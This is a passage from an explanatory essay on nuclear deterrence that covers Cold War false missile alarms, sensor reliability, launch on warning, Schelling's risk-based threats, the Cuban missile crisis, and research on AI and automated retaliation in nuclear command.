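The president would then have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later Defense Secretary. A missile from a submarine close to the coast might have left even less time. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", as the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts.

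### Why a missile shows where it came from

A ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight. Its warheads then coast through space under almost no force but gravity, so their path is part of an ellipse with the Earth's centre at one focus. A warhead's position and velocity at one moment determine the whole ellipse, so radar measurements of both are enough to calculate the target and the launch site. The infrared satellite also records where the exhaust first appeared. Neither estimate of the launch site had to be exact, because photographic satellites had already shown each side where the other's silos were.

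There were also few suspects. Only five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and until China deployed intercontinental missiles in about 1981, the Soviet Union was the only American adversary that could hit the US mainland with missiles from its own territory. In the earlier example of the known attacker, the threat deters as long as the victim has more than a one-in-three chance of identifying who attacked. The chance was far higher for a large missile attack during the Cold War.

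Submarines made identification a little harder, since a missile launched from the open ocean could belong to any navy that has such missiles. An American president would still have blamed Moscow, because by the early 1970s the only other countries with long-range missile submarines were Britain and France. Soviet leaders had to consider the United States, Britain and France, but all three were allies. A bomb smuggled in by ship or lorry would have no trajectory to trace, which would suit a group with no territory to retaliate against.

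A third country might also hope to start a war between the superpowers by disguising its own attack as one of theirs. Kennedy dealt with a related problem by assigning blame in advance. On 22 October 1962 he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. The Soviet Union would be blamed no matter who in Cuba fired, which gave Moscow a strong reason to keep control of its weapons there.

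### Two kinds of sensor

The American system combined sensors that relied on different physical effects, an arrangement called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat, and radars detect solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but not in a radar. In October 1960, echoes from the moon set off a false missile warning at a radar in Greenland. An infrared sensor would not have confirmed that warning, because the moon produces nothing like a missile's hot exhaust.

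A second sensor makes an alarm much more reliable if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. In 100 million nights there would be 1,000 attacks and about 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean only about a 1 percent chance of attack. An equally good second sensor would also detect all 1,000 attacks but would repeat only about 100 of the false alarms. When both sensors gave an alarm, the chance of attack would be 1,000 in 1,100, or about 91 percent.

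This depends on the errors being independent. Let π be the chance of attack, f the first sensor's false-alarm rate, and c the chance that the second sensor gives a false alarm whenever the first one does. After two alarms, the chance of a real attack is

π / (π + (1 − π) × f × c)

If both sensors send their data through the same faulty computer, c can be close to 1:

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm (c) | Chance of attack after two alarms | Average time between double false alarms |
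|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 91% | 2,700 years |
| 1% | 50% | 270 years |
| 10% | 9% | 27 years |
| 50% | 2% | 5.5 years |
| 100% | 1% | 2.7 years |

A sensor that detects nothing is also informative. If the second sensor would catch 99 percent of attacks and shows no missiles, the chance of attack falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. But waiting for the second sensor takes time, because a radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon.

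How much leaders should believe an alarm also depends on how likely they thought an attack was beforehand. In a crisis, they might put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm would raise it to 50 percent. That reasoning would be correct, but it means leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm from a technical fault when they are already afraid.

### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

| Date | Cause | Duration | What ended it |
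|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on live American displays | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip at NORAD put false numbers into messages | About 32 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the numbers made no sense |
| 6 June 1980 | The same fault | 17 minutes | The same checks |
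| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds probably fooled a Soviet satellite | About 23 minutes, by the duty officer's account | The duty officer judged the alarm false |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar crews mistook a research rocket for a missile | Minutes, or half an hour in one account | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

The best evidence on the 1979 false alarm is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with a covering note in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles approaching. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors showed no such missiles. Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, while Kimball (2019) says bomber and missile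 forces went on "full alert". Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records.

The alarm was convincing because the test data imitated a Soviet attack meant to destroy American bombers, silos and command centres (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The data passed from a test into the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce, so the National Security Archive calls the usual story, that someone loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. Brown told Carter that a new rule about connecting the test computer had ruled out a repeat. But in March 1980 test data went out as real on two consecutive days, once because an operator in Australia had set a switch wrongly (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980, *NORAD False Events*). Officers supervising the tests recognised both errors at once.

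Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the next alarms minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 submarine missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Later, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

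The sensors were working properly. The fault was in the equipment that relayed their data, so more sensors would not have prevented it. NORAD's own screens received data by a different route and never showed the false numbers, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Officers at the other posts could tell something was wrong because they also received data directly from the sensors.

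Within about three minutes of the first alarm, NORAD reported that its sensors showed no attack. Podvig is struck by how little difference this made at first. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. On 6 June Strategic Air Command again ordered its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. It had a reason to act early, since bombers still on the ground when an attack is confirmed may not escape.

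Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because the officers took no irreversible step. GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. But in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he suggested answering questions from others by saying there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

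Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, which is how alarm multiplies in Schelling's model. A defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. According to Brzezinski's *Missile Warning Incident*, the Pentagon then set up a permanent telephone connection between the command posts. Strategic Air Command's duty officers were also ordered, under most conditions, to check NORAD's figures against the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

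The best-known story from these years is less certain. According to Gates's memoirs, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to June 1980. The time of night fits the alarm of 3 June, but Gates blames exercise tapes, which are part of the November story, so he may have combined two events.

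### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Accounts of the 1983 alarm depend heavily on the memories of Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked satellite warnings. The system reported one American launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, seeing only five lowers the chance of an attack as much as the silent second sensor did in the example.

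Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out a likely cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle to keep out sunlight reflected from the Earth. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and high clouds over a missile base in Montana could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's view. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that reflections could not cause false signals in both at once.

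Popular accounts credit Petrov with saving the world, and a recent scholarly article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if he had trusted the warning system. Podvig, who accepts Petrov's account of that night, disagrees. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The alarm went automatically to several higher command posts, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Podvig knows the Soviet system well, but in 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that the launch arrangements of 1983 were unclear. Petrov could not have known what his superiors would do, but he correctly told them the alarm was false.

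The 1995 alarm came from a Norwegian and American rocket built to study the northern lights. It resembled a Trident submarine missile, and Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single missile exploding high above the country to blind its radars. Petrov's reasoning about small numbers would not have ruled out such an attack. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

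The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. A former CIA official called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Podvig rated its danger 3 out of 10 in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin on the day of the launch, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. Russia was then fighting badly in Chechnya, and the story reminded the West that Russia still had nuclear weapons. Podvig relies on people who knew the system, though, and Yeltsin's own statement is evidence against his account.

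### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. An enemy cannot destroy missiles that have already left their silos, so a country with vulnerable silos can strengthen its deterrent this way without rebuilding them. Even an attacker who only suspects that the missiles will be gone has less reason to strike. In the late 1970s the United States added such an option, called launch under attack, to its nuclear war plan, partly to keep Moscow "uncertain", according to the National Security Archive.

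Odom objected in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the silos were under attack. He added that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". The warning calculation supports his first point. Even after two independent alarms, a president who launched would have a 9 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A president who waited might lose most of the missiles in silos, but would still have the submarines at sea.

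Supporters of launch on warning can point out that officers have caught every false alarm so far. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* accepts that the checks are good but argues that they are not foolproof, and that keeping missiles ready for immediate launch makes any failure more dangerous. Deterrence also depends on assuring a rival that it will not be attacked if it holds back, and the policy may undermine that assurance, because a rival that knows about it has to fear an attack triggered by a false alarm. A country with safe submarines gains little from launch on warning in return for these risks, but one that relies mainly on silos, or expects its leaders to die in the first minutes, has a much stronger reason to want it.

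### AI in warning and command

Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the American military's nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) gives a more alarming account, describing the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command and control so that leaders can process information faster.

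AI might recognise a launch sooner than existing software. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the system on simulations, and an adversary might learn how to fool it. Officers may also trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* counters that armed forces are usually cautious, test their systems strictly and want them to work. It predicts that a country confident in its second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI, because it has less need to react quickly.

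AI could also undo the protection of separate sensors. If one program combines the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an error in that program affects both, and c in the warning formula moves towards 1. This would repeat the weakness of June 1980, when officers could catch the error only because they could also see the sensor data directly. Podvig warns in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that telephoning NORAD might not help if NORAD did not know how the AI had produced its assessment.

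Governments have mostly promised to keep a "human in the loop". In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made this promise for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress called for human control in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks they agreed easily because neither would ever have given up that decision. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

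Singer worries more about how much time leaders will have. He says they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check whether an attack is real and choose a response, and he expects hypersonic weapons that use AI to steer around sensors and defences to cut this to less than ten. Because these weapons manoeuvre instead of following a fixed ellipse, radar operators cannot calculate their targets from one measurement, although satellites can still detect the rockets that launch them.

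The word "informing" makes the American promise broader than the agreement with China, since it could cover warning as well as launch. But the Arms Control Association notes that governments have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold one another to such promises. A human could approve every step and still depend entirely on a machine's account of events. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* adds that AI used in intelligence or targeting can shape how leaders interpret a warning even if the warning system contains no AI. It calls for every nuclear-armed country to hold regular independent reviews that trace where AI enters these systems and what could go wrong.

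## Making a suicidal threat believable

With good warning and safe submarines, an American president could know who had attacked and could strike back, but neither gave him a reason to retaliate. Once the Soviet Union could strike back too, a president who retaliated would save nobody and might lose whatever had survived the first attack. In the formula for deterrence, r is the chance that a country carries out its threat, and this is why r was in doubt. President Nixon asked in 1970 whether a president's only option should be to destroy enemy civilians, given the "certainty that it would be followed by the mass slaughter of Americans" (quoted in Payne and Costlow, *Back to the Future*, 2023).

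The doubt mattered less when America threatened to retaliate for an attack on itself. A passage from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, tentatively distinguishes the homeland from everything "abroad". Threats to defend the homeland are credible even if unspoken, but a country has to work to make its threats to defend anywhere else credible. That includes extended deterrence, which means threatening retaliation for an attack on an ally.

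### From massive retaliation to Berlin

When Secretary of State Dulles announced massive retaliation in January 1954, the Soviet Union had few weapons that could reach the United States, so carrying out the threat would have brought relatively little harm to Americans. The threat became less believable as the Soviet arsenal grew. Suppose Moscow expected to gain 100 by seizing a US ally's territory and to suffer harm of 1,000 if the United States retaliated. The threat would deter Moscow only if it thought the chance of retaliation was above 10 percent. A chance that high was much easier to believe in if the Soviets attacked Chicago than if they blocked a road in Germany.

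The threat was hardest to make believable in West Berlin. The city lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany, and the roughly 12,000 American, British and French troops there could not have held it. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave, and he renewed the demand in June 1961. He could also increase pressure on the city in steps, none of which would be worth a nuclear war. President Charles de Gaulle of France asked Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France continued building its own bomb.

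American governments responded by looking for smaller threats. Lonsdale (2022), in *Extended Deterrence*, describes how they increasingly sought flexibility, moving from massive retaliation to flexible response and limited nuclear options, and attributes much of this shift to the problem of protecting allies. The war plans changed more slowly. Odom, the White House aide, described the plan of the 1960s and early 1970s as a "huge mechanical war plan" that ignored political context.

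### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Nixon's 1969 alert, if it was a bluff, relied on appearing irrational. A president could not easily bind himself to destroy his own country, and would not have wanted to.

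Schelling's solution was to leave part of the decision out of the threatener's hands. He observed that it is ordinarily a mistake to say that one *may* retaliate, because this admits that one will still be free to choose, and the adversary can guess what a sane government would choose. If the threatener does not fully control the decision, the threat becomes "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." A state can then make its threat believable by creating a situation in which a nuclear war might start, even if nobody believes the state would choose one.

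The chance could come from a false alarm, a local commander, an ally or a misread manoeuvre. It could also come from the way governments ordinarily make decisions. Schelling wrote that a decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished. Nobody, including the government itself, can predict all of this.

Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom, with the two adversaries roped together. Strategists before him had pictured the edge of a cliff, where a leader could stand safely and decide whether to jump. Nobody believes a climber who threatens to jump, but one who walks a little further down the slope puts both climbers in danger, and the other may give in to get him to come back.

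This changed the purpose of troops in Berlin or Germany. If the Soviet Union closed the roads to Berlin, the West could send an armoured column, although Soviet forces could certainly defeat it. Both governments would try to keep the fighting small, but they might fail. Moscow could end that danger by reopening the roads. A limited war could therefore deter the Soviet Union even if the West expected to lose it. Threatening only a risk of war also left room for mistakes. A government that threatens certain war must fight or be exposed as bluffing if its opponent cannot stop. If it threatens a 5% chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95% chance of avoiding war.

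A crisis that ended peacefully would not discredit the threat, because the risk of war could have been real even though war did not break out.

### How much risk each side will run

A simple calculation shows how far down the slope a side should be willing to go. Let W be the value of winning the dispute, C the value of conceding and D the value of disaster. If a side stands firm, it faces a chance p of disaster and otherwise wins, so standing firm is worth (1 − p) × W + p × D. This is better than conceding as long as

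p < (W − C) / (W − D)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk. If winning is worth 0, conceding −10 and disaster −1,000, it is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. Other values give other limits:

| Case | W | C | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ally's interests at stake | 0 | −10 | −1,000 | 1% |
| The country's own territory at stake | 0 | −100 | −1,000 | 10% |
| Winning also brings a gain | 10 | −10 | −1,000 | 2% |
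| Disaster ten times worse | 0 | −10 | −10,000 | 0.1% |

In the first two rows, both sides face the same disaster, but the one defending its own territory will tolerate ten times the risk, so two equally destructive arsenals do not cancel out. The limit on tolerable risk applies only to future risk. A government that has survived a dangerous week can reason that the next day adds very little danger, and it can reason the same way every day.

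*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) calls this limit a state's resolve and models a crisis as an auction in which the two sides bid by accepting risk. The side willing to accept more risk wins, but both sides run the risk until the loser quits. If both know which side is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute side would endanger itself by bidding and could not win. Crises happen when each side thinks the other will probably give way first.

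Even then they may be less dangerous than the limits suggest. In one of Powell's examples, a state willing to run a 10 percent risk for certain victory thinks there is an even chance that its rival's limit is 10 percent or less. It runs a risk of about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer makes victory more likely but never certain.

The model also explains why it is hard to learn from the historical record whether nuclear threats work. A state may avoid starting a dispute in which a nuclear threat against it would clearly succeed, and nobody makes a threat that would clearly fail, so historians see mostly the doubtful cases. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both sides of the debate over whether nuclear threats can force concessions have drawn unwarranted conclusions, mainly because most studies neglect this selection effect.

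### Limited retaliation

Powell identifies a second solution to the credibility problem, which received much less attention. A state can deliberately launch a small nuclear attack and hold back the rest of its force. The victim still has most of its cities to lose, so it has a reason to give in or limit its reply. Schelling mentioned a crude version that journalists had occasionally raised, in which the United States would destroy one Soviet city a day until Soviet troops left a country they had invaded.

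Carrying out such a threat can be rational. Suppose conceding is worth −10 to a state, and its limited strike has an 80 percent chance of making the opponent give way, an outcome worth 0. Otherwise the opponent replies with a strike worth −30 and the first state concedes anyway, for a total of −40. Striking is then worth −8 on average, slightly better than conceding at once. But if there is more than a 0.2 percent chance that the exchange grows into an all-out war worth −1,000, conceding is better.

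Limited retaliation avoids Schelling's reliance on chance only if both sides can be almost sure of keeping it limited. Schelling doubted that anyone could be, since nobody knew what a government would do after a nuclear explosion on its soil. In January 1974 Nixon ordered planners to prepare more limited options anyway. These options gave a president an alternative to mass slaughter, but an opponent under attack might not have been able to tell that the strike was limited.

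### October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. Many of his advisers first wanted to bomb the sites, but he chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". He announced it on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 24 October Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war. Soviet ships carrying more missiles turned back.

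Although the blockade could do nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, it started a confrontation that grew more dangerous while it lasted and that Khrushchev could end by withdrawing them. Schelling had written in 1960 that threats meant to make an opponent act often take this form, with the punishment continuing *until* the opponent complies. In a private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that American missiles leave Turkey as well.

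On 27 October, several things happened that neither leader had ordered. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Another U-2 pilot lost his way near the North Pole and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the American fighters sent to protect him carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

In the Atlantic, American destroyers had trapped a Soviet submarine, B-59, and were dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The United States had told the Soviet government what the signals meant, but the message apparently never reached the submarine's crew, who were out of radio contact in stifling heat with their batteries nearly flat.

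Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, said that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and helped calm him. Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and Savitsky took this for an attack. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky ever meant to fire the torpedo. The accounts agree that B-59 went home without using it.

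That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador. He offered the promise not to invade Cuba, and said the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months if Moscow kept their removal secret. Khrushchev, who had also received Castro's alarming letter, announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles.

Schelling's theory needs a real danger of war that nobody chooses, as RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* notes. The events of 27 October are good evidence that this danger existed, but weaker evidence that it worked as a threat. A danger influences leaders only if they know about it, and Kennedy never learned about B-59's torpedo. The torpedo could have killed millions of people, but it gave neither side any bargaining power. The loss of Anderson's plane was different, because both leaders heard of it quickly and could see that they were losing control.

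Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would have gone to war at between one in three and even. If winning is valued at 0 and disaster at −1,000, the critical-risk formula implies that running a one-in-three risk of disaster makes sense only if conceding is worse than −333. Kennedy may have been thinking of a smaller war, or exaggerating afterwards. His offer to remove missiles from Turkey suggests that he was looking for a less damaging way out than conceding or risking disaster.

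### Leaders who tried to lower the risk

Much of what Kennedy and Khrushchev did looks like an attempt to reduce risk rather than manipulate it. Kennedy refused to bomb the battery that had shot down the U-2 and ordered the crews of the missiles in Turkey not to fire without his authority. Khrushchev kept his ships away from the blockade and forbade his commanders in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The political scientist Richard Betts called Schelling's strategy a "risk-maximizing approach", a description that does not fit either leader well.

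Powell replies that the theory never required leaders to enjoy danger. At each stage they must choose between giving in and holding out a little longer, and they may hate holding out but hate giving in more. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials in 1962 believed war could come without anyone deciding on it in cold blood, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to affect what Moscow could do.

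This answers the charge that reluctance refutes the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any behaviour short of immediate surrender now fits. Powell's auction also leaves out an important part of the 1962 crisis, Kennedy's attempt to make it safer while keeping up his demands, because its players decide only when to quit. Powell noted that a state expecting to win at the present level of conflict would want to reduce the danger of escalation. The United States had overwhelming conventional strength around Cuba. In a later model by Powell, a challenger can trade military power against risk, and it uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

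### Tripwires and reputation

American troops in Europe were often called a tripwire because a Soviet invasion could not avoid killing them, which was supposed to bring the United States into the war. Schelling thought it more accurate to imagine a series of wires than the usual single wire that either worked or didn't. Each wire might or might not set off a general war, and the odds rose as the invader crossed more of them. In his version, deterrence depends less on the president's anger. A president might prefer losing the Berlin garrison to losing New York, but once Americans were fighting Soviet troops, he might not get to make that choice.

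Governments also tried to protect their reputations, believing that an adversary who saw them back down in one place would doubt them everywhere. This was a common argument for standing firm in Berlin and later for fighting in Vietnam. Daryl Press tested this belief in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), using records of what leaders said privately about their opponents before the Second World War and in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Khrushchev repeatedly let his Berlin deadlines pass, but American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's present power and interests rather than past behaviour.

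He studied only a few crises, and leaders may not bother to discuss a reputation they all take for granted. Still, his evidence weakens the case for fighting a war mainly to keep a reputation for fighting. It is more favorable to tripwires, which change the present situation.

### Perimeter

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

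The officer could still have refused, so Perimeter did not make retaliation certain. It reduced what an attacker could gain by killing the leadership, and it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait during a doubtful alarm, because they no longer had to launch before they died. But Moscow kept it secret, which limited its value as a deterrent, as secrecy had with Eisenhower's delegation of authority. Perimeter also did not make threats over places like Berlin more believable, since it responded only to nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

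Schelling had imagined a machine for forcing an opponent to meet demands, a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a total war if the wheel stops on the wrong number. Its owner would show it to the Russians, demonstrate that he could not switch it off, and wait for them to comply. Schelling meant this as an analogy, and added that the more automatic the box was, the less reason an opponent would have to test its owner's nerve.

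### Nuclear threats backed by AI

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would make an aggressor's threats more effective. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft on the way. Three groups of British respondents read the scenario:

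| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None; about 39% either way |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
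| Effect on the perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 percent of respondents facing the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 percent of those facing Putin's own decision. Support for defying it was still between 42 and 47 percent. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which may be why the threat's effect on willingness to defy it was less clear.

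The politicians' answers do not fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to make people back down by making a launch seem more likely, but the politicians backed down more without rating a launch as more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Either is possible, but a nine-point difference among 117 respondents is only ten or eleven people. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a later article for a general audience, simplifies these results by saying that the automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

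They do not recommend such systems and worry that a government might want one for aggression, though others have called for an American Dead Hand to guarantee retaliation. The United States, Britain, France and China have all made some commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, and Russia has not.

A real government would also find it harder to make the threat believable. The experimenters simply told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. NATO would have to verify that itself, and it would know that Putin had a strong reason to keep a secret override, which would let him make the same threat with less danger to Russia. If NATO answered with an automatic system of its own, both sides would have given up the ability to back down.

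## Hotlines and unspoken bargaining

Two governments that had both automated their threats could not tell each other that they were ready to stop. A threatened state needs to know which act would bring retaliation. It also needs an alternative it can live with, or it may react like Schelling's "trapped lion". Sometimes it needs to be told that it has made a mistake, for example that the bombers on its radar are only on exercise. Rivals can settle some of this through tacit bargaining, in which they reach limits through actions and expectations instead of explicit agreement.

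### Matching a silent partner

Schelling gave a few dozen people puzzles in which they had to match the answer of a partner they could not consult:

| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Choose a place in New York City to meet | Grand Central Station | More than half |
| Choose a time for the meeting | Noon | Nearly all |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
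| Call heads or tails, when one player earns more from heads and the other from tails | Heads | 31 of 44 |

People coordinated without communicating by looking for a focal point, a solution that each expects the other to expect. A focal point need not be fair. In one puzzle, two players each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, one won $3 and the other $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither won anything. Of the 22 people who would have earned more from tails, 15 still chose heads, because they preferred a smaller prize to none.

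In another puzzle, two commanders each had to choose a front line on a map, knowing that their troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Most people in either role chose the river. The 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines.

Schelling called his sample unscientific, and many of his subjects probably shared the habits of people in one American university town. He noted that two mathematicians might meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular field, a spot other people would be unlikely to consider. American and Soviet generals had less in common than his subjects did, but they could all recognise a river on a map as an obvious boundary.

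### Limits in Korea

Germany, Britain and the United States all had poison gas in the Second World War and did not use it on the battlefield. Schelling thought "no gas" was almost the only limit they could have agreed on without discussing it. "Some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, and each side would have had to guess the other's answers.

Schelling explained in the same way why neither side used nuclear weapons in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. By the late 1950s, some nuclear weapons were small enough that people called them just another kind of artillery. He accepted that the physical difference was shrinking, but he thought both sides still expected each other to treat any nuclear explosion as a break with the past. No size of weapon or type of target stood out as a limit, so the only obvious one was no use at all. A single use would weaken that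 limit in every later war. He thought governments could strengthen the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, for instance by negotiating a test ban, or weaken it by using nuclear explosives to move earth.

Other limits in Korea followed borders and coastlines. American pilots mostly stayed south of the Yalu River, the border with China, and communist aircraft did not attack American bases in Japan. Soviet pilots secretly flew fighters over Korea, and the US government kept quiet about it.

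The United States had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Korea. Its stockpile was small and it wanted to save it for a war in Europe, its allies objected, and there were few suitable targets. Focal points better explain why the limit was set at zero than why Washington wanted a limit.

The Korean War also showed the danger of having to guess an opponent's limits. In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the thirty-eighth parallel, the prewar boundary between North and South Korea. American officials distrusted the ambassador and suspected a bluff. The troops crossed, and China entered the war.

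### Slow messages in October 1962

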